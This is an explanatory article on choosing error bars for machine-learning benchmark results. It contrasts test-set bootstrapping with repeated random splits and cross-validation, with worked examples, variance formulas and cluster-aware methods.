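# Error bars for machine-learning benchmark results: repeated random splits or bootstrapping a fixed test set

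## What a benchmark score estimates and why it varies

A machine-learning benchmark is a set of examples with known answers and a rule for using them to score models. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, gives the basic recipe: split the data into a training set and a test set, do anything at all with the training set, and rank the resulting models on the test set. The split matters because a model can memorise its training examples, which makes its success on them a poor guide to its success on new ones.

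A benchmark score is usually a single number, such as the percentage of test examples that a model gets right. The number would probably have been different with other test examples, other training examples or a second run of the training program. Researchers therefore often add an error bar, a "plus or minus" that indicates how much the number might have differed. They compute error bars in several ways, and the results are not interchangeable. *Error bars*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, warns that some papers show the spread of results under different conditions, others show the uncertainty due to a finite test set, and authors do not always say which.

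Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 labelled examples, which its makers have split into a fixed training set of 800 and a fixed test set of 200. A researcher trains a classifier (a model that sorts examples into categories) on the training set, and it gets 170 of the 200 test examples right, or 85%. The error bar the researcher should put on that score depends on what the score estimates.

### True error and measured error

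Suppose that all examples, past and future, come independently from one large population. Write X for an example's input, Y for its correct answer and g for the trained model. A loss ℓ scores each prediction; for a classifier the usual loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The true error of the trained model is its average loss over the whole population:

e(g) = E[ ℓ(g(X), Y) ]

where E stands for the average over random draws of X and Y. Nobody can observe this number, since nobody has the whole population. The researcher can observe the average loss on a test set T of m examples:

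ê(g, T) = (1/m) × [ ℓ(g(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(g(xₘ), yₘ) ]

In the example m is 200 and the measured error is 30/200, or 0.15. So long as the test examples played no part in building g, the measured error is unbiased: its average over all the test sets that could have turned up is exactly e(g). Any one test set can still be lucky or unlucky. (Accuracy is one minus this error, so an error bar for one serves for the other.)

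### The trained model and the learning method

The classifier in the example is one of many that the researcher might have ended up with. A learning method, A, is the whole procedure that turns a training set D and a seed s (the number that fixes the random choices in training) into a trained model, g = A(D, s). Another 800 examples from the same population, or another seed, would have given a different g with a different true error. The average of all these true errors is the expected error of the method at training size n:

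ē(A, n) = E[ e(A(D, s)) ]

where the average runs over training sets D of n examples and over seeds s.

The estimand is the quantity a researcher wants to estimate, and here there are two candidates. The true error e(g) is the error rate that the trained classifier g would have on an unlimited supply of new cases. The expected error ē(A, 800) is the average error rate of the classifiers that the same training procedure, A, would produce from new training sets of 800 cases. The definition includes the training size because most methods do better with more data, so an estimate of ē(A, 800) is not quite an estimate of ē(A, 1000).

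Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, define the same two quantities. They observe that a practitioner about to deploy a model cares most about the error of that particular model, while a researcher comparing fitting algorithms may care more about the average error. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, likewise argue that scoring fixed predictors may be enough for deployment, but that the research literature studies learning algorithms.

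Most methods have hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate or the size of a network that someone has to choose before training. Eve and colleagues count that choice as part of the method, along with any early stopping, provided that everything it uses comes from the training set. In the example, the researcher might hold back 150 of the 800 as a validation set, try twenty settings and keep the one with the best validation score. All of these steps are part of A. The best validation score can't replace the test score, because the researcher used it to choose the setting, as Cho (2025) explains in the lecture notes *Machine Learning*.

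### Dietterich's questions

Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, illustrated this distinction with two products. A company that makes an instrument for classifying blood cells collects labelled cells, trains a classifier and builds it into the instrument, so it needs to know how accurate that classifier is. Another company sells an e-mail program with a junk-mail filter that keeps relearning from the messages each user flags. It has to choose a learning algorithm, and needs to know how good the algorithm's classifiers tend to be.

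Dietterich also sorted the statistical questions by aim (predicting accuracy or choosing between two candidates) and by whether there is enough data to set some aside for testing. This makes eight questions within a single domain.

| Question | Plenty of data | Little data |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate is this classifier? | 1. Separate test set, binomial interval | 2. No direct answer; question 6 as a stand-in |
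| Which of two classifiers is more accurate? | 3. Separate test set, McNemar's test | 4. No direct answer; question 8 as a stand-in |
| How accurate are the classifiers that this algorithm produces? | 5. Several disjoint training sets, one test set | 6. Cross-validation |
| Which of two algorithms produces more accurate classifiers? | 7. Several disjoint training sets, analysis of variance | 8. Holdout and resampling tests |

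Cross-validation means splitting the data into, say, ten parts, training on nine and testing on the tenth, and repeating this until each part has been the test set once. Dietterich thought a ninth question, about which algorithm does better across many domains, was perhaps the most fundamental, and he left it to future research.

With little data, then, researchers estimate how well the algorithm performs and apply that estimate to the classifier. Bates and colleagues proved that, for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error, given the training inputs. The estimate therefore can't show whether a particular fit is better or worse than usual for those inputs. The proof covers only the linear case, but earlier researchers had also noticed that the estimate and the true error are weakly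 correlated.

### Where the variation comes from

A benchmark score has four sources of variation. The most obvious is the choice of test examples. Dietterich notes that one classifier can beat another on a particular test set even though the two would do equally well on the whole population. Small test sets make this problem worse. The second source is the choice of training examples, because adding or deleting a few can change the resulting classifier a great deal. The statistician Leo Breiman called this instability and found it to be a serious problem for decision trees.

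Scores also vary with the random seed, which determines, among other things, a neural network's initial weights and the order in which training runs through the examples. Using the same seed does not always give the same result. According to the University of Edinburgh notes, even code that uses no random numbers can produce different models from the same data, because parallel processors round numbers differently from run to run, and the effect can be as large as that of changing the initial weights.

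Tuning is the source of variation that researchers most easily overlook. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) extended the formal account of benchmarking to include it. A random search may select different settings when repeated, and even a systematic grid has arbitrary spacing and end points. If A includes tuning, s has to represent these choices too.

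Dietterich's own list includes mislabelled examples instead of tuning. If a fixed fraction of the test labels are wrong at random, no algorithm can get its error below that fraction. Random labelling errors are part of the population here, so e(g) and ē(A, n) already include them.

### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

The standard deviation, σ, describes how much results differ from one another. The standard error describes how much their average would vary if somebody repeated the whole measurement on new data. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. The average of N independent results has variance σ²/N, so its standard error is σ/√N.

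Suppose 25 timed runs of a program have a standard deviation of 2 seconds. Their average then has a standard error of 2/√25 = 0.4 seconds. Another 75 runs would reduce the standard error to 0.2 seconds but leave the standard deviation at about 2, because extra runs don't make the program's timing any steadier. The same goes for retrained models. The University of Edinburgh notes recommend reporting the standard deviation of the models' performances, not the standard error, to show how far the next fit may land from the average. The standard error formula, σ/√N, also requires independent results. Repeated splits of one dataset share examples, so averages over them need a corrected variance.

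For large N, the average is roughly normally distributed, so it falls within two standard errors of the true mean about 95% of the time. The usual 95% confidence interval is therefore the average plus or minus about two standard errors. The 95% is a property of the procedure. If many researchers each drew fresh data and built an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. The proportion that actually do is called the coverage, and it is defined only for a specific estimand, the quantity being estimated. The same procedure can cover e(g) 95% of the time and ē(A, 800) much less often.

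### Splitting the variance of a score

Let S be the measured error of a model that a method produced from a random training set and seed, on an independent test set. Its distance from the method's expected error has two parts:

S − ē = [ S − e(g) ] + [ e(g) − ē ]

The bracket S − e(g) is the luck of the test set, and e(g) − ē is the luck of the training run. Now square both sides and take the average. For any given g, S − e(g) averages to zero, because the measured error is unbiased. The cross term therefore vanishes, which leaves the law of total variance:

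Var(S) = E[ Var(S | g) ] + Var( e(g) )

The term E[ Var(S | g) ] is the test-sampling noise, and Var( e(g) ) is the training variation. Eve and colleagues make the same split but call the two terms evaluation noise and training instability. When each answer is either right or wrong, Var(S | g) equals e(g) × (1 − e(g)) / m, so the test-sampling noise is inversely proportional to the test set size m, while the training variation does not depend on m.

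Suppose a method produces a model with a true error of 10% half the time and 20% the other half, and the test set has 400 examples. The variance from test sampling is the average of 0.10 × 0.90/400 and 0.20 × 0.80/400, about 0.0003, which is a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. The variance from training is 0.05², or 0.0025, a standard deviation of 5 points. The variances add up to about 0.0028, so scores have a standard deviation of 5.3 points. A test set a hundred times larger would reduce that only to 5.0. The expected error is 15%, although the method never produces a model with that true error.

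Training variation divides further by the same law, into a part due to the training data and a part due to the seed:

Var( e(g) ) = Var( E[ e(g) | D ] ) + E[ Var( e(g) | D ) ]

These parts of the variance add up to the total because the seed's part is an average over training sets. Variances measured by changing one source while holding the others fixed do not add up this way, and Bouthillier and colleagues caution that summing them does not give the total variance.

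Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, use the two layers to estimate a particular model's true error. They assume that the true errors of models from different splits scatter around a mean with variance τ², the training variation, and that each measured error scatters around its own true error with variance σ², the test-sampling noise. One of their estimates is a weighted average of the model's own test score, with weight 1/σ², and the average score over many resplits, with weight 1/τ². In their simulations with 150 examples, the average over resplits was closer to the model's true error than the model's own score when the test part was small, and the reverse held when it was large. On bike-rental data, with 80 examples for training and 220 for testing, the two were about equally accurate, and the weighted average reduced the typical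 estimation error by about 5%. This is compatible with what Bates and colleagues proved, because resplitting can estimate the average error for a method even though it may not reveal how a given model differs from that average.

### Two procedures called "bootstrap"

The bootstrap is a general way to estimate a standard error by computer. It repeatedly draws N items with replacement from the original N, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes the statistic each time. Over many repetitions, the spread of the recomputed values approximates the spread across new samples from the population. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, writes of "different flavors" of the bootstrap. In benchmarking, the important difference between them is whether the procedure retrains the model.

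In the test-set bootstrap, the researcher resamples the 200 test examples and rescores the same classifier each time, so the spread reflects only test-sampling noise. When Bouthillier and colleagues bootstrap the data, they instead draw a training set with replacement, train a new model on it and test that model on the examples not drawn. This out-of-bootstrap scheme is a form of resplitting despite its name, and its results also vary with the training data.

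Cho also describes a bootstrap with retraining, in which the researcher resamples the data and then divides the result into training and test parts. If the division is purely random, copies of one example can end up in both parts. With 1,000 draws from 1,000 examples and 800 of them used for training, the chance that a test example has a copy in the training part is 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or about 55%. Testing only on examples that were not drawn avoids the problem.

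### What "85%, plus or minus something" could mean

In the narrowest sense, the 85% is the classifier's accuracy on only the 200 test examples. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, calls this benchmark accuracy and distinguishes it from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of similar questions. If the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 85% and needs no error bar.

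Usually the researcher means more than that. If the claim is about how this classifier will do on new examples, the error bar has to reflect test-sampling noise, which the 200 test results are enough to estimate. If the claim is about the method, the error bar also has to reflect training variation, and the researcher has to choose between a standard deviation, which describes how far the next classifier could land from the average, and a standard error, which describes how precisely the results estimate that average. The checklist for NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, now asks authors to state which factors of variability their error bars capture and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error (quoted in Recht, 2025, *Standard error of what now*).

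The researcher in the example does not yet have the data to support a claim about the method. One training run produces one classifier, which is not enough to estimate how much classifiers vary between runs.

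## Deciding which error bar a benchmark calls for

More training runs would supply the missing data, but researchers can't retrain every model, and some test sets lose their value once mixed with the training data. Researchers can decide most cases by answering five questions, preferably in this order.

1. Is the claim about one trained model or about a method? For one trained model, the test-set bootstrap is enough.
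2. Can the researcher retrain the model? If not, the data can only support a claim about the trained model, even if the researcher would rather make one about the method.
3. Does the predefined split carry meaning? It does when the organisers keep the test labels secret, when the test examples are more recent than the training examples or come from other patients or hospitals, and when the researcher wants to compare a score with earlier scores on the same test set. Secret labels make a random resplit impossible. In the other cases a resplit is possible but answers a different question.
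4. How large is the dataset? At 85% accuracy, a test set of 200 examples leaves a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, and a test set of 20,000 leaves about 0.25. Resplitting helps most with small datasets, because it tests the method on far more of the data than one small test set contains. With a very large test set, most of the remaining uncertainty about a method comes from training.
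5. What does one training run cost? The cost limits the number of resplits and determines whether the researcher can afford to repeat the tuning on each of them.

The computing budget comes last because it affects how well a researcher can support a claim, but not what the claim is. Researchers who start from the budget tend to repeat whatever takes the least computing. According to Bouthillier and colleagues, most deep-learning evaluations measure only the effect of the random initial weights, which contribute a small part of the variance.

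### What each scheme captures

The table compares the test-set bootstrap with two schemes that retrain the model. The column for random resplits also covers cross-validation and the out-of-bootstrap scheme.

| Source of variation | Test-set bootstrap | New seeds on a fixed split | Random resplits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of test examples | Yes | No | Yes |
| Choice of training examples | No | No | Yes |
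| Seed | No | Yes, but only as it shows on this test set | Yes, if every run has a new seed |
| Tuning | No | Only if every run repeats the tuning | Only if every split repeats the tuning |
| What the results estimate | True error of this model, e(g) | Average score of the method on this split | Expected error of the method, ē(A, n) |

With random resplits, the researcher needs the corrected variance to turn the spread of the scores into a standard error.

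Eve and colleagues point out that averaging over many seeds on a fixed split removes the luck of each run, but not the error that every run shares because of which examples are in the test set. If the training program is deterministic, repeating it adds no information. The spread between seeds can also exaggerate how much the models differ in quality, because two runs can miss different test examples and still be about equally good. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* reports that standard training runs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-classification datasets, vary significantly in test-set scores but little in performance on the population the test set was drawn from.

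### A closed model reached through an API

An API here is a service that lets a researcher send questions to a model on a company's servers but gives no control over its training. Bouthillier and colleagues state that their framework, which recommends varying the data split and everything else in training, does not apply to models that researchers are simply given. The only source of variation left is the test data.

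The test-set bootstrap is therefore the right choice. Splitting the questions at random would achieve nothing, because when no model is being trained, a random half of the questions is just a smaller test set. If the model's answers to the same question vary, the researcher can ask each question several times and average the results. This reduces the noise in the answers, but it can't show how the model would do on other questions.

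Even when a model is closed, the researcher can still control other parts of the method, such as how the prompt is chosen. Suppose someone tries twenty prompts on 100 labelled questions, keeps the best one and tests it on another 100. Choosing the prompt is a kind of training, and it is easy to repeat. The researcher can repeatedly resplit the 200 questions, choose a prompt again each time and report how well this way of choosing prompts works with that model.

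### A small dataset without an official split

When a dataset has no predefined test set to preserve, any single split adds chance variation to the result. Small datasets are common. Eve and colleagues found that more than half of the most used 20% of datasets on OpenML, a public repository of machine-learning datasets, have fewer than 1,000 examples. They also list well-known benchmarks of about that size, such as MBPP, with 974 programming problems, and PubMedQA, with 1,000 labelled medical questions. They advise splitting repeatedly.

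Survival analysis predicts how long it takes until an event such as a death or a machine failure. In *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026) compared ten survival-analysis methods on 49 datasets with between 26 and 100,000 examples, using five-fold cross-validation throughout. They split the training part of each fold again, 80 to 20, and chose the hyperparameters on the smaller piece, so the test examples played no part in the tuning. They repeated this for each of three criteria for choosing the hyperparameters, which made 1,470 experiments, each limited to 15 hours of computing. In the smallest dataset a test fold contains only five or six examples, so the score on any one fold is very weak evidence by itself.

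Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, resplits a dataset whose examples are language models, each described by its scores on many benchmarks. The method picks a few informative benchmarks using models that others have already evaluated, then predicts a new model's scores on the other benchmarks. Smola never trains a language model, but can rerun the selection and prediction as often as necessary.

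Smola divided the language models into ten parts at random, held out each part in turn, and did this five times, running every selection rule on the same 50 splits. The interval for the difference between two rules uses the corrected variance, which makes it 2.6 times as wide as one that treats the splits as independent. This correction affects what Smola can conclude from a table of 118 models and 114 benchmarks with most scores missing. The first benchmark picked by one rule explained 32% of the variance in the other scores, and the first pick of another rule explained 49%, but the corrected interval for the difference included zero.

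### A competition with hidden test labels

Competition organisers usually publish labelled training examples, withhold the test labels and score the submissions. To the organisers, each entry is a finished model, and Bouthillier and colleagues put competitions in the same class as models bought through an API. The organisers can bootstrap the test set and, because they have every entry's predictions, rescore all the entries on each resample and count how often the winner changes.

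The winner of a benchmark competition may often change with the test set. Bouthillier and colleagues note that with hundreds of contestants, the choice of a winner is bound to be somewhat arbitrary, because another test set might have produced a slightly different ranking. Eve and colleagues give the example of PatchCamelyon, a challenge to classify microscope images of lymph-node tissue, in which the top entries were statistically indistinguishable.

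An entrant who doesn't have the test labels can't bootstrap the test set, because they have no individual results to resample. If the metric is accuracy, they can still calculate a standard error from the score and the size of the test set, because the variance is e(g) × (1 − e(g)) / m, where e(g) is the error rate and m is the number of test examples. For example, an entrant with 85% on 200 hidden examples can report a standard error of 2.5 points. For more complicated metrics, the score and test set size aren't enough, so the entrant depends on the organisers for an error bar.

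An entrant who wants to claim that the method is good, not just the entry, can repeatedly resplit the public training examples. With 800 examples, each split might use 640 for training and 160 for testing. The average test error estimates ē(A, 640), which is probably a little worse than the method's error when trained on all 800.

### An official split by time or group

Suppose a hospital trains a model on scans from before 2025 and tests it on scans from 2025 to see whether it still works on later patients. A random resplit would put scans from the same months, and perhaps the same patients, in both the training and test sets. This would make the test easier, so the score would probably go up.

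Smola faced this problem when testing whether a selection of benchmarks stays useful for language models released later. In each table with release or submission dates, Smola used the models from before a cutoff for training and the later ones for testing. A given cutoff allows only one such split, so Smola drew 2,000 bootstrap samples of the new models instead of resplitting, and used the same samples for every selection rule. According to the paper, the interval covers the sampling of new models but not the variability of the selection. The rules might have picked other benchmarks if the set of old models had been slightly different.

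As a control, Smola also split the same models at random 50 times, keeping the training and test sets the same sizes, and compared the average score with the score on the split by date. The difference gives an estimate of how much the passage of time worsens the score, but a rough one, because there was only one split by date. A split by date can also reflect unrelated changes. Smola dropped the mathematics tasks of one leaderboard because their scoring program had changed over the leaderboard's life, so older and newer models had not all been scored the same way.

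Aben­chmark that is officially split by group, such as by patient, allows more resplitting than one split by date. If the dataset has many patients, the researcher can assign whole patients to training or test at random, which keeps test patients out of training as the official split does. The bootstrap then has to resample whole patients too, because ten scans of one patient contain less information than one scan from each of ten patients. If the groups are only two or three hospitals, few different splits are possible, and a bootstrap over so few groups is unreliable.

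*AmbiModBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines resplits and a bootstrap in this way. The benchmark tests how well a model predicts the response of cells to a change in the activity of one gene. For one cell type with data on 1,089 genes, the researchers made six random splits, with 871 genes for training and 218 for testing, and refitted the models on each. Some genes appeared in several test sets, so the 1,308 test results came from only 792 different genes. The researchers then resampled these genes with replacement 10,000 times, keeping all the results for a gene together. Their best model predicted the direction of the response 2.31 percentage points better than a simple average of the training responses did (95% interval 1.45 to 3.18).

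Although the study averages results over six rounds of training, this interval is a test-set bootstrap. The resampling never refits a model, and Huang and colleagues describe the intervals as "conditional on the evaluated splits and fitted models". The interval therefore doesn't allow for the chance that six other splits would have produced better or worse models. The researchers address that separately by reporting that the gain was positive in each of the five splits they hadn't used in earlier work. This is useful evidence, though weaker than it looks, because all the splits share the same 1,089 genes.

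### A model too costly to train twice

Developers don't train a large language model 25 times to put an error bar on its score. They have one trained model and can bootstrap the test set, which requires only the saved test results. The error bar then supports claims only about that model, such as "Our model gets 85%, plus or minus 5 points." It doesn't show that a new training method gives better models, because another training run might have turned out differently.

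Sometimes only one stage of training takes a lot of compute. Eve and colleagues took language models that others had already trained, such as BERT, and fine-tuned them (trained them further) to predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews. Fine-tuning took little enough compute that they could repeat it on up to 20 splits. Error bars from such an experiment describe fine-tuning as a method, given that starting model. They don't capture how the results would change if someone trained BERT again from scratch.

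Tuning may also take up most of the computing time. A researcher can then tune once and vary everything else, which cut the computing time in one experiment by Bouthillier and colleagues from 1,070 hours to 21. The error bar then leaves out the variation from tuning, and the paper should state this. A developer could also repeat the whole procedure with much smaller models. This gives a rough idea of how much the results vary, but large models may not vary by the same amount.

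### An official random split and cheap training

In the running example, the researcher can report both error bars if the makers of the benchmark split its 1,000 examples at random and published all the labels, and if a classifier takes a few minutes to train. The researcher should then report both, because readers may want either.

The official score comes first, since it is the one that readers can compare with earlier papers. The classifier gets 85% of the 200 test examples right, and the 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from about 80% to 90%. Suppose the researcher then makes 25 random resplits, again with 800 examples for training and 200 for testing, and repeats the tuning on each. The scores average 83% and have a standard deviation of 3 points. Dividing by √25 would give a standard error of 0.6 points, which is too small because the splits share examples. The corrected variance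 gives 1.6 points and a 95% interval for the method from about 80% to 86%. A results section could put it like this:

> One trained model scored 85% accuracy on the official test set (95% interval 80–90%, from bootstrapping the test set). Mean accuracy over 25 random resplits, with tuning repeated on every split, was 83% (95% interval 80–86%, using a corrected variance).

The second result also helps readers interpret the first. The official score is 2 points above the average, which is unremarkable when scores on single splits have a standard deviation of 3 points. If it were 10 points above, the researcher would have reason to check whether the official split was random.

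If a researcher developed the method while looking at the 800 official training examples, resplitting will put many of those examples in the new test parts. Repeating the tuning on every split redoes the automatic choices, but it can't undo decisions the researcher already made by hand. Researchers in language processing also disagree about whether random splits make better tests than standard ones, which is another reason to keep the official score in the paper.

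### What NeurIPS asks authors to state

The NeurIPS conference rejects papers submitted without a completed checklist. One of the 16 questions in the 2026 version covers error bars and statistical significance (NeurIPS, 2026). Authors should state which factors of variability their error bars capture, whether they show the standard deviation or the standard error, how they calculated them (for instance with a formula, a library function or a bootstrap), and what they assumed. Authors may show one standard error instead of two if they say so.

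The checklist also warns against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values. This happens easily with high scores. For a classifier that gets 99% of 200 test examples right, two standard errors are 1.4 points, so a symmetric interval would end at 100.4%.

The checklist doesn't tell authors which sources of variation to cover, so a "yes" can mean very different things. *Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction for Local Coverage* (2026) reports averages over five repeated splits with 95% confidence intervals, while *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) provides bootstrap confidence intervals for its main results. *Rollout Cards* (2026) answers "yes" without any error bars, explaining that it regrades results others have already released and that the regrading involves no randomness. That is a fair answer if the claim is only about those results,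 but a claim about how much regrading would change other systems' scores would need an error bar.

Authors may also answer "no" if they justify it. *UGG* (2026), which presents a generative model of geometry, answers "no" and explains that it reports standard benchmark metrics but no error bars, intervals or tests. NeurIPS gives the amount of computation required as an example of a proper justification. This is a good reason not to retrain a model many times, but authors could still bootstrap the test results they already have, so it is a poor reason to report no error bar at all.

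### How often researchers use cross-validation

The broadest figures come from medicine. Eve and colleagues cite two papers. Kolasa and colleagues (2024) analysed 220 systematic reviews of machine learning in healthcare, covering 10,963 studies. According to the reviews, fewer than 14% of the studies used cross-validation. Roberts and colleagues (2021) examined 62 studies that applied machine learning to chest images of COVID-19 patients and judged the analysis in most of them to be at high risk of bias. Relying on a single held-out set for validation was among the three main reasons.

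Bouthillier and colleagues cite a survey of papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020. They conclude from it that researchers use a single split into training, validation and test data instead of cross-validation because fitting a deep-learning model takes so much computation.

The 14% probably underestimates actual use, because a review may not mention cross-validation even when a study used it. Some of the other studies will also have had good reasons to keep a fixed test set, such as wanting to test on patients from another hospital. None of these figures measures how often studies report error bars, since a study can cross-validate and report only the average, or use a single test set and report a sound bootstrap interval.

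## Bootstrapping a predefined test set

Bootstrapping the test set takes a few seconds of computing. It is a substitute for collecting many new test sets, and it assumes that the existing one resembles the population closely enough for the resampled scores to vary about as much as scores on new test sets would.

### The procedure

1. Run the trained model on all n test examples and save each result: the correct answer, the model's prediction and any numerical score that the metric uses.
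2. Draw n of the saved results at random with replacement.
3. Compute the metric on the drawn results, exactly as for the original test set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 10,000, and keep every value.
5. Take the standard deviation of these values as the standard error of the score.
6. Sort the values and take the 250th and the 9,750th as the ends of a 95% interval. Statisticians call this the percentile interval.

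The score to report is still the one from the original test set. Extra resamples make the two percentiles steadier but don't add data. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) uses 10,000 resamples for every result, but its intervals are still wider on its smaller test sets, one of which has only 45 questions.

The percentile interval can be too high or too low when the resampled values are lopsided around the original score. The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap uses the same resamples but takes its endpoints from different percentiles. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) explains that the adjustment depends on two numbers. One measures bias and comes from the share of resampled values below the original score. The other measures skewness and comes from recomputing the metric with each of the n examples left out in turn. If both are zero, BCa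 gives the ordinary percentile interval.

### Plain accuracy needs only a formula

In the running example, the classifier gets 170 of 200 test examples right. Each draw from the saved results therefore has an 85% chance of being a right answer, and the number of right answers in a resample follows a binomial distribution. With unlimited resamples, the bootstrap standard error would be exactly

SE = √( p̂ × (1 − p̂) / n ) = √( 0.85 × 0.15 / 200 ) ≈ 0.025

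where p̂ is the observed accuracy. This is the familiar 2.5 points, with its interval from about 80% to 90%, and the percentile interval is the same to the nearest point. For accuracy, then, the bootstrap is a slow way of approximating a number that a researcher can work out on a calculator.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) considers bootstrapping, which was common practice in language-model evaluations, unnecessary whenever the score is an average over many questions. If the questions can earn partial credit, the standard error is the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by √n. The binomial formula doesn't apply to partial credit and usually gives too large an error bar, because partial scores vary less than all-or-nothing scores with the same average. Miller found the formula misapplied to partial-credit scores in the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models.

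The formula is also a good check on a bootstrap program. Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, bootstrapped the test results of nine kinds of model. On 1,635 yes-or-no questions, the language model RoBERTa had an accuracy of 0.77 with a bootstrap standard error of 0.010, which agrees with the formula. On a fake-news dataset with 1,267 test items, a simpler classifier had an accuracy of 0.66 and a bootstrap standard error of 0.018, but the formula gives 0.013. Chance variation across their 100 resamples is too small to explain the gap, so the set they resampled may have been smaller than the one they list.

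### Metrics without a simple formula

Many metrics are not averages over examples. Suppose the classifier in the running example looks for a rare condition, which 40 of the 200 test examples have. It finds 25 of them, misses 15 and raises 15 false alarms. It is right about the other 145, so its accuracy is still 85%. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 25/40. Its recall, the share of real cases that it finds, is also 25/40. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

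F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.625

Statisticians can derive an approximate standard error for F1 with calculus, but with the bootstrap the researcher only has to recompute F1 on each resample. The standard error is about 0.06, or 6 points, compared with 2.5 points for accuracy on the same test results. It is larger because F1 ignores the 145 examples that the classifier correctly labeled negative and depends only on the remaining 55.

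Standard errors can differ even more between metrics on real data. For one language model on the fake-news dataset, Yuan and Zobel report bootstrap standard errors of 0.017 for accuracy, 0.049 for precision and 0.007 for recall. A paper that reports all three metrics therefore needs an error bar for each.

The same procedure works for AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. With 40 positive and 160 negative examples, AUC compares 6,400 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each positive example appears in 160 of them. The bootstrap accounts for this dependence if it resamples the examples and then forms the pairs again, rather than resampling the pairs themselves.

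Some resamples may contain no positive examples, which leaves recall and AUC undefined. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, discards such resamples. If this happens often, the test set has too few positive examples to estimate recall well. Anglin calculates that a researcher who expects a recall of 0.90 and wants a 90% interval of 5 points either way needs about 99 positive examples. If a quarter of the texts are positive, the researcher would need to label 396 texts.

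Medical imaging has an extreme version of this problem. Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology*, rebuilt a published system that detects blur, pen marks and other flaws in microscope slides. The usual metric in this field is a pooled F1, for which researchers add up the correct and incorrect pixels over all slides and calculate F1 once from the totals. A test set of 24 slides contains a huge number of pixels, but pixels from one slide resemble each other, so the slides are the independent units. They are also very unequal, as four of them hold 70% of the flawed pixels that count towards the score. A standard formula for the effective number of units is

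(w₁ + w₂ + …)² / (w₁² + w₂² + …)

where each w is the number of such pixels on one slide. It gives 6.2 here, so the 24 slides are worth about six equal ones. The 95% interval for a single F1 score was nearly 0.4 wide, while papers in the field present differences of 0.01 or 0.02 as results.

### Test examples that come in groups

Suppose that the 200 test examples in the running example are five scans from each of 40 patients. If the classifier gets one scan of a patient wrong, it is more likely to get that patient's other scans wrong too. Write ρ for the correlation between the results on two scans of the same patient. The total of m results, each with variance σ², then has variance

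mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [ 1 + (m − 1)ρ ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, a term from survey sampling. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.3 it is 2.2, so the standard error rises by a factor of √2.2, from 2.5 points to about 3.7. The 200 scans contain as much information as 91 independent ones.

An ordinary bootstrap would miss this, so the cluster bootstrap draws 40 patients with replacement and includes all five of a patient's scans each time it draws that patient. For averages there is again a formula, the clustered standard error, which Miller recommends for language-model evaluations. Essentially, the researcher adds up (s − s̄) within each group, where s is the score on one example and s̄ is the overall average. The researcher then squares each group's total, adds up the squares, divides by n² and takes the square root.

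Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for real models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times as large as the ordinary one (1.34 against 0.44). On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.9 times as large. The MGSM ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem, close to the 0.3 assumed for the scans.

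The cluster bootstrap needs a reasonable number of groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested it on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that makes many variants of each school mathematics problem by changing the details in a template. Qiu ran a small language model on a large pool of these problems, repeatedly drew 100 of them from either many or few templates, and checked how often the 95% intervals contained the model's score on the whole pool.

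| How the 100 problems were drawn | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval is about 13.5 points wide in every row, although the scores in the last row vary more than three times as much as those in the first. Resampling whole templates corrects most of this, but with ten templates the interval still misses the true score too often. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories, Qiu drew 40 tasks at a time. The cluster bootstrap's coverage was 53% when the tasks came from two repositories and zero when they came from one.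 With one repository, every resample is the same, so the interval has no width.

A researcher with few groups therefore has to get ρ from elsewhere. Qiu estimated it from other questions or from the published results of other systems, then multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This raised coverage to 93–98% on the concentrated test sets, but coverage was as low as 76% for a score that gives credit if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

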